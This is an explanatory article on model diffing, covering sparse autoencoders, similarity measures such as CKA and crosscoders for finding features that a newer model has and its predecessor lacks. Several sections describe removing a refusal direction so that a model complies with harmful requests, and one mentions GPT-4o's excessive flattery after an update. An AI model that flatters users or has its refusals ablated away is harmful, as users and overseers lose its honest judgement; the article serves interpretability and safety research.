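# Comparing a new AI model with its predecessor to find new internal structures

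## What is compared and what counts as new

Model diffing is the practice of comparing two AI models to find and explain differences in their internal workings or behaviour. The name comes from software engineering, where a "diff" tool lists the lines that changed in a program so that a reviewer can read those instead of the whole program. *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a plain-language account from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a million-line program in which 50 lines have changed. Developers of a new language model can similarly study it from scratch, or they can start with its predecessor, an earlier model that people already know something about, and look at what has changed.

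Comparing a new model with its predecessor saves effort, and it can in principle reveal changes that nobody thought to look for, whereas tests of a model's behaviour catch only the problems that somebody thought to test for. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering after an update in April 2025. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that comparing the updated model with the previous version could have exposed the change before the public encountered it. This hypothetical use illustrates the method's purpose but is not evidence that it works.

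The idea of model diffing predates the tools for it. OpenAI's Clarity team first formulated the problem in 2018, according to *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024). Clarity was the part of OpenAI's safety group that set out to interpret "the thoughts of neural networks" (Irving, 2019, *Safety at OpenAI*). Chris Olah, who led the team, presented model diffing as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. Later that year, in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger (2019) described the aim as comparing models in terms of high-level concepts, and added that an overseer could use the same technique to follow how one model changes during training.

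To compare two models concept by concept, researchers need a way to list the concepts in each. They could do that for models with billions of parameters only by about mid-2024, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In October 2024, Lindsey's team at Anthropic revived model diffing with the crosscoder, a tool that learns a single list of concepts for two models at once.

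### What the tools examine

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and after each layer it has an *activation*, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. In the question "How do I pick a lock?", the word "lock" has one activation after the tenth layer and another after the eleventh.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, those two lists are closely related, because a layer adds to what it receives instead of replacing it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write this as

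h(new) = h(old) + attention + MLP

where h is the activation, the attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP term is the result of a further computation on the token's own activation. The running total is the *residual stream*. If the tenth layer adds something that marks the question as being about burglary, the thirtieth can still pick it up, unless a layer in between has cancelled it.

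The usual working assumption is that a *feature*, a property of the input or of the model's state that the model represents, corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. An activation is then roughly a weighted sum of these directions. For example, the activation at the word "lock" might contain a lot of "door hardware", some "practical question" and a little "illegal entry". Barez and colleagues treat this as only a useful approximation, because some features are curved or spread over several interacting subspaces.

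Models also appear to hold far more features than an activation has numbers, which is possible because the features' directions don't have to be at right angles. A sheet of paper has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three arrows 120 degrees apart can share it fairly well if the model seldom uses two of them at once. This packing is called *superposition*, and it is still a hypothesis for large language models. If it is right, each number in an activation takes part in many unrelated features, so comparing two models number by number reveals little about their concepts.

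A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a small separate network that converts an activation h into a much longer list z, almost all zeros, and then rebuilds the activation from the few entries that remain. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction ĥ, the second penalises large or numerous entries in z, and λ sets the balance. Each entry of z is a *latent*, and its *decoder vector* is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. If a latent is active on "pick a lock" and "hot-wire a car" and on little else, a researcher might label it "breaking in". That label is a guess about what the latent represents, and the latent is only an estimate of a feature. Badly trained SAEs duplicate or merge features.

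Two more terms complete the basic kit. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large collection (its pretraining). A developer might, for instance, continue training on dialogues in which an assistant answers politely and declines certain requests. *Steering* means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, and watching the output. The standard example concerns refusal. Arditi and colleagues took the average activation on requests that a model refuses and subtracted the average on requests that it answers:

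r = mean(h, refused) − mean(h, answered)

Adding a multiple of the direction r can make a model refuse a harmless request, and removing the r component can make it comply with a harmful one. Such a result is evidence that r influences refusal, but it doesn't explain how the model arrives at a refusal. The intervention may also disturb other features.

### Three kinds of predecessor

The easiest predecessor to compare with is usually an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the same model saved partway through training. The two share an architecture, a tokenizer (the rule for cutting up text) and a source of data, and the later weights were trained from the earlier ones. A given position in the activation therefore plays a similar role in both, so subtracting one activation from the other gives a meaningful result. The match is only approximate, however. An SAE trained at one checkpoint works less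 well at another, and Barez and colleagues report that feature directions keep drifting after their meaning has settled.

When a fine-tuned model is compared with the version before fine-tuning, the newer model has inherited the older one's weights but trained on a different kind of data. The amount of change varies widely. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses two descendants of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that show the range. One was trained for a single pass over a small dataset meant to change its conversational tone. The other was trained on over 5.5 trillion further tokens of code-heavy text, then trained anew to follow instructions. Both are called fine-tunes, though the second process looks more like another pretraining. A lightly fine-tuned model may well be closer to its predecessor than a finished model is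 to an early checkpoint of itself, so the ordering from easy to hard is only a rough guide. Some researchers, including Blasi Núñez's team, use "model diffing" only for this comparison, while the survey by Barez and colleagues applies it to any two models.

A separately trained earlier release is much harder to compare with the new model, because the two began training from different random values and don't share coordinates. No operation in the residual stream singles out particular axes, so rotating the whole space and adjusting every component to read and write in the rotated version would leave the model's computation unchanged. Two training runs can therefore represent refusal along unrelated directions.

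Separately trained models can also differ in other ways that make them harder to compare. If their activations differ in length, subtraction isn't defined. If their tokenizers differ, "unlocking" may be one token in one model and two in the other, and Jiralerspong and Bricken needed a separate alignment step before they could pair activations. It also isn't obvious which layer of a 32-layer model to compare with which layer of a 36-layer one. The training data will also differ, often in ways that outsiders cannot check. Anthropic likens comparing a model with its fine-tuned version to tracking changes in next year's edition of an encyclopedia, and comparing separately trained models to vetting an edition in another language, for which the editor first needs a bilingual dictionary.

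A researcher can't tell from a release number which of these situations applies. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a study of how 105 language models choose among possible one-word answers, includes two releases from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Under ordinary sampling, v3-0324 gave the same answer eight times out of eight in 35 of 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in only 7. The two are still closely related because, according to DeepSeek's documentation, v3.2 was developed from the earlier line through continued training, without a separate pretraining run.

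### Four meanings of "new"

Suppose a newer model refuses to give burglary advice that its predecessor would have given. A researcher finds a latent that is active on such requests in the newer model, and finds no counterpart in the older one. At least four different changes would fit this observation, and they have different consequences, so the observation alone doesn't show that the newer model has a new refusal feature.

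The predecessor may have lacked the information, with nothing in its activations that separated a burglar's question from a locksmith's or led from that distinction to declining. This is the strongest meaning of "new" and the hardest to establish, because it requires showing that something is absent. Even if a latent is missing from the predecessor's dictionary, the predecessor may still have a representation that can steer it towards refusal. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, had assumed that fine-tuning taught refusal as a new capability, but found that models with only pretraining already refuse many harmful requests. Leaked ChatGPT transcripts in the pretraining text may be part of the reason, but Meta's LLaMA 1, whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT, refuses as well.

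Alternatively, the predecessor had the concept and the newer model represents it along a different direction. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, measure such changes in language models that have had further training on images. They start the newer model's SAE from the older one's weights, so that each latent keeps its index, and then take the cosine between the latent's old and new decoder vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular). Batra's team reads a low value as a sign that training has reassigned the latent to visual structure. But the same concept may have moved, or the latent may have taken on a different concept. Checking that the latent responds to visual input narrows the possibilities without excluding either explanation. If the refusal direction had only rotated, the model might refuse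 the same requests as before, but a monitor built on the old direction would start to miss refusals. Barez and colleagues warn that dictionary methods cannot yet distinguish a feature that fine-tuning introduced from one that it rotated.

The newer model may also use an old feature in new contexts. For example, the predecessor might have used a refusal direction for questions about explosives, and the newer model might use the same direction for lock-picking too. Kissane and colleagues found something like this in Google's Gemma 2 9B and in Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Adding the fine-tuned model's refusal direction to the pretrained model produced more refusals, and removing the direction almost eliminated them. They concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened a mechanism that was already there. Lindsey and colleagues describe one way to look for such reuse, which is to apply the predecessor's SAE to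 both models and note which latents are active on a prompt in only one of them. However, this SAE can only describe the newer model in terms of old concepts.

Finally, the *circuit* may be new. A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together carry out a computation. The predecessor could represent both "this request is harmful" and "decline" but have no connection from the first to the second. Fine-tuning would then add the connection without changing the features. Comparing feature lists at one layer could easily miss this. The mechanism may have changed between LLaMA 1 7B and its fine-tuned descendant, because removing the refusal direction stopped the descendant from refusing but did not stop the pretrained model. Kissane's team is cautious about this result because the pretrained model often gave poor answers of every kind, and that general weakness might explain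 the difference.

Referring to a single refusal feature is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals, from safety refusals to admissions that the model can't do a task, and finds a distinct direction for each. SAEs trained on the activations suggest that the sets share a core of latents, while other latents are specific to a category. One round of fine-tuning could therefore reuse the core, rotate part of it and add a latent for a single category. A researcher who asks whether refusal is new would need to specify which part they mean.

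### The premise behind the method

Model diffing is useful only if most of a model's structure carries over from its predecessor and the rest is small enough for people to inspect. Blasi Núñez and colleagues expect the important things to be in the rest, because troublesome behaviours typically arise during fine-tuning. The difference between the two models excludes any flaws they share. There is some evidence that structure carries over in fine-tuned models. Lindsey and colleagues cite findings that these models often rely on the same mechanisms as before, and that SAEs trained on the earlier version largely still work. They describe these results as offering hope that fine-tuning makes a small set of changes, and the evidence supports little more than that.

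A small fraction can still be a great many features. Batra's team counts a latent as altered if its cosine is in the lowest quarter and it responds to visual input. By this rule, about 5% of roughly a million latents count as altered in one model and about 20% of some 416,000 in another, or very roughly 50,000 and 83,000. The researchers chose the one-quarter cut-off, so these totals partly reflect that choice. Counting only latents tied to questions about spatial relations reduces the totals to 711 and about 1,400. But this requires knowing beforehand which behaviour is of interest, which gives up some of the advantage over ordinary testing. Anthropic similarly concedes that one comparison can surface thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may matter.

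For separately trained models, the premise also depends on an assumption called universality. In its weak form, models trained on similar tasks learn similar algorithms but may encode them differently. In its strong form, their internal representations also converge. If only the weak form holds, a researcher has to translate between the models before comparing them, and a faulty translation can look just like a real difference. Barez and colleagues consider the weak form better supported. The evidence for the strong form comes mostly from numerical measures of similarity between models' representations, and recent work has found those results fragile.

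## Measures of overall similarity between two models

Much of the evidence about convergence comes from measures that reduce the comparison of two models to one number. They are also an easy way to start comparing a new model with its predecessor, because they don't require training a dictionary or labeling features. A researcher runs the same texts through both models, records the activations at one layer of each, and computes a score that usually ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). A score of 1 means something different for each measure, because each is designed to ignore certain differences.

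### How the measures work

The matrix X contains the older model's activations, and Y contains the newer model's. Each row holds the activation for one text, and each column holds one coordinate of the activations. The researcher first centres the data by subtracting each column's average from its entries. The same row in both matrices must represent the same text, but the matrices can have different numbers of columns.

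*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible across the texts. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the narrower model has no directions left. The score is the average of the correlations. Applying any invertible linear map (any mixture of rotating, stretching and shearing that loses no information) to X or Y leaves the score unchanged, so if both models represent burglary, CCA can match the two representations perfectly even when their directions and strengths differ.

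In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved that a measure which ignores all such maps can't tell representations apart once they have at least as many columns as rows. For activations 4,096 numbers long, a comparison on 4,000 texts would therefore be uninformative. CCA also gives a direction that the model barely uses as much weight as a dominant one. SVCCA, a variant that Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017, discards the minor directions first. It ranks perpendicular directions (the *principal components*) by how much the activations vary along them, keeps enough to account for a set share of the variance, usually 99%, and applies CCA to those. The discarded 1% may well include a feature that appears in few texts.

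*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith's team proposed as the alternative, compares relations between texts. For each model, take the dot product of the activations for every pair of texts. The result is a table of which texts the model represents as alike, and CKA measures how well the two models' tables agree. In the linear version, the same number comes directly from the activations:

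CKA = ‖XᵀY‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

Here ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating the activations leaves every dot product unchanged, and scaling them all by the same factor cancels out, but stretching a single direction changes the score. Kornblith and colleagues wanted the score to be sensitive to stretching because networks that start from different random values tend to develop similar large principal components, which suggests that the activations' lengths along different directions carry information.

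*Nearest-neighbour overlap* is simpler. It compares the texts whose activations are closest to those of a given text, such as "How do I pick a lock?", in each model. If the ten closest texts in the older model and the ten closest in the newer one have six in common, the score for that text is 0.6. The score for the pair of models is the average over all texts. Rotation and uniform scaling don't affect the score, and neither does any other distortion that leaves the lists of closest texts unchanged, however much the distances change.

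*Stitching* joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of the other. The researcher runs a text through the older model up to some layer, converts the activation with a small trained map, often linear, and feeds the result into the later layers of the newer model. Neither model's weights change. If the joined network performs about as well as the newer model alone, the older model's activations contain what the newer layers need for that task. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls this a rigorous test of functional interchangeability. It is more direct than the other measures, but a stitch with good average accuracy could still fail on the few texts where a new feature matters, and a more flexible map may compute the missing feature itself. Researchers also use stitching to score whether a single latent is exclusive to one of two separately trained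 models.

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | ignores | ignores | ignores |
| SVCCA | ignores | ignores | ignores if it keeps the same subspace |
| Linear CKA | ignores | ignores | responds |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | ignores | ignores | responds |
| Stitching with a linear map | ignores | ignores | ignores |

Because of these differences, two measures can contradict each other. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes an experiment that stitched a network to itself and trained the connecting map to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy barely changed. By comparison, stitches between different networks had an average CKA of about 0.9.

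### Three small changes, worked through

Suppose a layer of the older model has 100 uncorrelated features, each with variance 1. Then XᵀX is n times the identity matrix, where n is the number of texts, and ‖XᵀX‖_F is 10n. The factors of n cancel in CKA, so they can be left out.

Let the newer model keep all 100 features and add one more, independent of the rest, with variance v. The numerator is still 100, and ‖YᵀY‖_F becomes √(100 + v²), so

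CKA = 100 / (10 √(100 + v²)) = 1 / √(1 + v²/100)

If the new feature is as strong as the others (v = 1), CKA is about 0.995. But if the feature is rare, taking the value 1 on one text in a thousand and 0 on the rest, its variance is about 0.001 and CKA differs from 1 by about 5 parts in a billion. Chance alone would make any two training runs differ by far more than that.

Now add nothing, and instead make one of the existing directions ten times as long. The numerator is 10² + 99 = 199, and ‖YᵀY‖_F is √(100² + 99), or about 100.5:

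CKA = 199 / (10 × 100.5) ≈ 0.20

The change that adds nothing therefore produces by far the lowest score, while adding a rare feature has no visible effect. CCA doesn't help either. It gives exactly 1 in all three cases because the 100 old features are still there to match. A plain linear regression that predicts Y from X does a little better, since the new feature appears as unexplained variance, about 1% in the first case and 0.001% in the second.

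CKA behaves this way because it weights each direction by its variance. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), a study of how instructions placed before a prompt alter a model's activations, proves a related bound in which the leading term of CKA's shortfall from 1 grows with the square of the size of the change. The study presents this robustness to small changes as a reason to use CKA, but it is a drawback when looking for a rare new feature.

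Other examples make it seem less likely that the low score in the third case is due only to the particular numbers chosen. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs pairs of networks that are aligned by its own definition but have a CKA of 2M/(M² + 1), which approaches 0 as the parameter M grows. It proposes removing differences of scale and redundant copies before comparing networks. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can also lower the CKA of otherwise identical representations.

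### Tests on trained networks

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) asked in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* whether the measures respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) but not to other changes (specificity). They worked partly with BERT, an early family of transformer language models.

To test specificity, they compared BERT models that differed only in their random starting values. Under a weighted version of CCA, the seventh layer of one model was further from the seventh layer of another than from any other layer in its own model. CKA did better on this test. To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from one layer's activations, smallest first, and checked how accurately a simple classifier could still predict a sentence's sentiment from what remained. They counted the damage as detectable once the measured distance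 between the original and altered activations exceeded the distance between two models with different starting values.

CKA reached that threshold only after 97% of the components had been removed, when the classifier's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). The weighted CCA reached it with about 55% removed and accuracy at 75%. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations onto the other and measures the remaining gap, reached it with about 85% removed and accuracy at 70%.

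Ding and colleagues then built a benchmark of 30,480 examples to test whether internal distance tracks differences in behaviour. It did on most language tasks, to varying degrees. The exception was the test that most resembles model diffing, in which a hundred BERT models trained with different random seeds varied in how well they handled antonyms and numbers. Internal distance barely reflected these differences. Its rank correlation with the gap in accuracy was at most 0.24 for antonyms and 0.12 for numbers, whichever distance measure the researchers used.

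Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, changed CKA scores while preserving a network's useful structure. They began with 20,000 artificial points in two 1,000-dimensional cubes and moved one cube as a block. Every point kept its position relative to the others in its cube, and the two cubes stayed separate, yet CKA between the original and moved versions quickly fell below 0.2. They repeated this with an image classifier's activations, moving one class in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA dropped to around 0, although a single linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy.

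Moving a single image far enough also lowered CKA. Davari's team proved that, as the distance grows, CKA approaches a limit proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the smaller group's share of the points. For one outlier among 10,000 images, that factor is about 0.0001.

They also retrained the classifier so that the CKA values between its layers formed patterns they chose, including a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, while its outputs stayed nearly constant. Accuracy was between 85.3% and 85.7%, compared with 85.9% for the original. They examined one of the manipulated networks and found that training had displaced a subset of a single class, much as in the earlier experiments, although they had not specified that method.

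A developer has no obvious reason to make these changes, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may not arise in many applications. Still, they cite earlier work in which a few dominant data points accounted for the high CKA between later layers of large, normally trained networks. High scores can also mislead. CKA was relatively high between the early layers of a properly trained classifier, one trained on random labels and one never trained, although their filters looked drastically different.

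One response is to use measures that depend only on the order of distances. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) tests several of these by disturbing 2% of the points, reasoning that a reliable measure should stay close to 1 when 98% are unchanged. That is reasonable if the 2% are noise, but if they are the texts on which a new feature is active, a measure that passes this test will show almost no change. A single number can't be both very robust to outliers and very sensitive to rare features.

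The broadest comparison is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with six tests, 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets. No measure did best across the whole benchmark. CKA ranked first on language models, eighth on vision models and 11th on graph neural networks.

Of the six tests, the closest to finding a new feature is the one that checks whether a measure can tell apart models that rely on different features. Klabunde and colleagues added artificial hints to the training data that gave away the correct label, reliably for some groups of models and unreliably for others. A good measure should rate two models from the same group as more similar than two from different groups. In an example with image classifiers, CKA separated the groups perfectly, scoring 1.00. With BERT models judging the sentiment of film reviews, it scored 0.38, while three neighbour-based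 measures tied for the best score of 0.64. CKA had the best overall record on language models, but it did poorly on this test, at least in that example.

### Scores that rise with the size of the model

Standard CKA can make unrelated models look alike when it is computed on too few texts. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the score tends towards 1 as the number of columns (activation dimensions) grows relative to the number of rows (texts), even for random data. For two unrelated sets of unstructured random activations with d dimensions and n texts, the score is roughly d/(n + d). With d = 4,096, that is 0.8 for 1,024 texts and about 0.04 for 100,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller, but there is still little reason not to use the corrected version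 of CKA.

Differences in size between successive models can bias similarity scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wider models get higher centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores by chance, and that depth adds a second bias. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare (1,152 for a 32-layer model and a 36-layer one), which raises the best score expected by chance.

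Their correction works for any measure. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each text's activation in one model is paired with some other text's activation in the other, and recompute the score. Repeating this, 200 times in their synthetic experiments, shows what scores arise when there is no relationship. The value that only 5% of them exceed becomes the new zero:

calibrated score = (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if that is negative

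If the reported figure is a maximum over layers, the researcher must apply each shuffle to all layers at once and recompute the maximum. Correcting each pair of layers separately doesn't remove the bias from taking a maximum. Neighbour overlap needs much less correction, because its chance level, k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, doesn't depend on width.

### Are models converging?

Gröger's team developed the correction to re-examine a well-known claim. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argued that different networks represent data in increasingly similar ways, and that the distances between data points in vision models and language models become more alike as the models get larger. They proposed that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's ideal forms. They mainly measured nearest-neighbour overlap,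 with k = 10, on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions.

Gröger and colleagues recalculated similarity for 204 pairs of vision and language models and found that most of the trend in CKA came from model size. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are close to which, but not on the distances between them, and called this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reaches a similar view by requiring the distances between shared neighbours to agree more and more closely. As the requirement tightens, alignment falls towards zero.

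Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether models agree even on neighbours. With only 1,024 candidates, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. Given millions, the vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches the photograph's caption with one that names the same make. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the pool to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

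Finding the same ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much harder test, but a fairly convincing control suggests that this difficulty alone does not explain the drop in agreement between vision and language models. Pairs of models that handle the same kind of data kept an overlap of between 0.35 and 0.62 when the pool grew in the same way. When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1% of the pool at every size, the agreement between vision and language held steady. The models evidently share broad categories but arrange the details differently. On this reading, the "local" agreement that survived in Gröger's analysis was not very local, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%.

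Koepke's team also checked whether the original trend continues in newer language models. Alignment with the vision model levels off as scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rise, but the trend partly continues on two benchmarks closer to plain text prediction. The team didn't scale up the language and vision models together, so alignment could still increase if both were scaled up.

The Platonic representation hypothesis is still disputed. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) observes that there is no consensus on what the supposed shared representation would be. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the original idealised argument requires distances to agree across models, but neighbour overlap does not constrain distances. In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun offered a proof of the hypothesis for JEPAs, a class of models that learn by predicting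 representations. In November, *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) disputed a proof of this kind.

Koepke and colleagues' control measurements are the most useful figures in this debate for comparing a new language model with its predecessor. Six language models from different families ordered the captions within an image category very similarly, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98, which is encouraging for comparisons of separately trained language models. But an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 means that 38% to 65% of an item's nearest neighbours differ, so even models of the same kind differ considerably in their details.

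If the strong form of convergence were true, differences between successive models would be easier to spot but would still need careful interpretation. A more capable model might gain a feature because it had moved closer to the common endpoint. Other capable models would then probably gain it too, and we would learn little from it about this model's own training. If only neighbourhoods converge, distances and directions can change throughout a model without the model gaining any new concept, and a comparison will find many such changes. Some methods don't depend on which form of convergence holds. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), for instance, trains one dictionary for four language models and treats convergence as background without relying on it.

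A high score also can't rule out new features in practice. A CKA of exactly 1 would rule them out for the texts tested, because one set of activations would then be a rotated and rescaled copy of the other, with all the same linear features. But the score can be 0.999999995 even when the new model has a rare new feature, as the worked example shows.

### Matching layers and choosing where to look

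The strongest evidence for CKA comes from a narrower task, matching layers between networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different random starting values, then used each measure to find, for every layer in one network, the most similar layer in another. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 9.9% to 15.1% for versions of SVCCA and at most 10.6% for plain CCA. In transformers the gap was much smaller, and every measure did reasonably well. CKA also matched networks of different depths sensibly, placing the deeper network's additional layers between those of the shallower one. A researcher can use it to decide which layer of a 36-layer model to compare with the tenth layer of a 32-layer predecessor.

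The scores can also help a researcher decide where in a model to look. When Kornblith's team compared networks trained on two different sets of images, the early layers were similar and the later ones were not, so the later layers are the natural place to look for effects of the change in data. With a new language model, a researcher could compute the score layer by layer and investigate where it drops. The drop should be larger than the one between two training runs that differ only in their random seed, if such runs are available, and it should appear in more than one measure. Neighbour overlap is an average of scores for individual texts, so a researcher can also read the texts with the lowest scores, which are those whose neighbours have changed most.

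Even a well-checked drop in similarity at layer 20 could come from a new feature or from an old one that the newer model represents or uses differently. Telling these apart requires matching the two models feature by feature.

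## How a crosscoder finds features that only one model has

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models, which avoids having to pair up latents from SAEs trained separately on each. Pairing is hard to do reliably because SAE training is partly random, so a latent without a match might reflect a real difference between the models or only chance in training.

### From paired activations to shared latents

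The researcher runs both models on the same text and records activations at one layer of each, usually near the middle. Each token yields a pair of activations, h_old and h_new. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) compared Google's Gemma 2 2B with its chat version using 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from conversations with chatbots.

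The choice of text can affect which features the crosscoder finds. Kissane's team used a plain format for the conversations because Gemma's official chat format often broke the older model. But they suspected that some chat-specific features are active mainly on the official format's markers, in which case the plain format would hide them.

For each latent, the crosscoder computes a single number from the pair:

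z = ReLU(e_old · h_old + e_new · h_new + b)

The vectors e_old and e_new determine how much each model's activation contributes, b is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training sets all of these. The crosscoder then rebuilds both activations from the same values of z, using separate decoder vectors for each model:

ĥ_old = Σ z d_old + c_old

ĥ_new = Σ z d_new + c_new

The sums run over all latents, and c_old and c_new are constants. A latent's two decoder vectors can point in different directions and even have different numbers of entries, so the models don't need to share coordinates or have the same number of activation dimensions. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a crosscoder treats features as the same if they are active on the same data, even if their directions differ. The design also extends to more than two models, and Lindsey's team tried it on three models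 of different sizes.

### Why the penalty adds the two lengths

In its original form, the crosscoder's training minimises

‖h_old − ĥ_old‖² + ‖h_new − ĥ_new‖² + λ Σ z (‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is an L1 penalty on z, as in an SAE. The penalty multiplies z by the decoder lengths because training could otherwise halve every z and double every decoder vector, which would halve the penalty without making the dictionary any sparser.

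Apart from this penalty, a crosscoder is an SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end. Such an SAE would normally use the joint length √(‖d_old‖² + ‖d_new‖²) in place of the sum. This difference matters a great deal for finding latents that only one model uses.

Suppose a latent has z = 1 and a newer decoder vector of length 1, and the older model's activation contains the same feature at a faint strength c. Let x be the length of the older decoder vector. With the sum, training chooses x to minimise

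(c − x)² + λx

The best value is x = c − λ/2, or zero if c is below λ/2. If λ = 0.4 and c = 0.1, the older decoder vector disappears. With the joint length, training minimises

(c − x)² + λ√(1 + x²)

and for small c the best value is about c/(1 + λ/2), or 0.083 in this example. It reaches zero only if c does. The reason is that making x slightly larger than zero costs λ per unit of length under the sum and almost nothing under the joint length.

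The joint length also reduces the penalty when two one-sided latents are combined into one shared latent. A latent with length 1 in both models has a penalty of 1.41λ, whereas two one-sided latents of length 1 have a total penalty of 2λ. Under the sum, the penalty is 2λ either way. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, an update from Anthropic's interpretability team, confirm that the joint version doesn't produce exclusive latents. Lindsey's team found that the joint version gives a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, so it may still be preferable when nobody needs to separate the models.

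The example also shows a weakness of the sum, because the crosscoder would present the feature as new even though the older model had it at strength 0.1.

### The relative decoder norm

After training, the researcher measures how unevenly the two models use each latent. The *relative decoder norm* is the newer model's share of the total decoder length:

r = ‖d_new‖ / (‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖)

Take a toy crosscoder with three latents and activations only two numbers long:

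| Latent | d_old | d_new | r | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum-style reply | (0, 1.9) | (0, 0.1) | 0.05 | old only |
| Door hardware | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.50 | shared |
| Request to decline | (0, −0.2) | (0, −3.8) | 0.95 | new only |

If the latents have values 1, 2 and 1 at the word "lock" in "How do I pick a lock?", and the constants are zero, the rebuilt activations are (6, 1.7) for the older model and (6, −3.7) for the newer one. The first number is the same for both models and comes from the door-hardware latent. Nearly all of the difference in the second number comes from the two one-sided latents. The third latent is active for both models because they share a single z, but it contributes almost nothing to the older model's activation, since d_old is so short.

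Papers define this measure differently. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, use the older model's share, so a value near 1 means that only the older model uses the latent. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide by the larger length instead of the sum:

½ × ((‖d_new‖ − ‖d_old‖) / max(‖d_new‖, ‖d_old‖) + 1)

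*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses the same form to compare two network designs. Both formulas give 0 when only the older model has the latent, 0.5 when its two vectors are equally long, and 1 when only the newer model has it, but they differ in between. A latent whose newer vector is four times as long as its older one scores 0.8 by the share and 0.875 by Minder's formula. Minder's cut-off of 0.9 for latents exclusive to the chat model corresponds to a share of 0.83, whereas Mishra-Sharma's team requires a share above 0.95. Counts of "exclusive" latents from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. All values of the relative decoder norm below are shares.

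The midpoint can also shift. In Minder's comparison, the chat model's activations were larger overall than the base model's, which moved the whole distribution of r towards the chat model. A shared latent can then have r above 0.5 even though it plays the same role in both models.

### Shared latents that point in different directions

A latent with r = 0.5 can still have a different direction in each model. If the newer decoder vector for "door hardware" were (0, 3) instead of (3, 0), its length and relative norm would stay the same, but the cosine between the two models' vectors would fall from 1 to 0. Both models would represent door hardware on the same texts, but along different directions.

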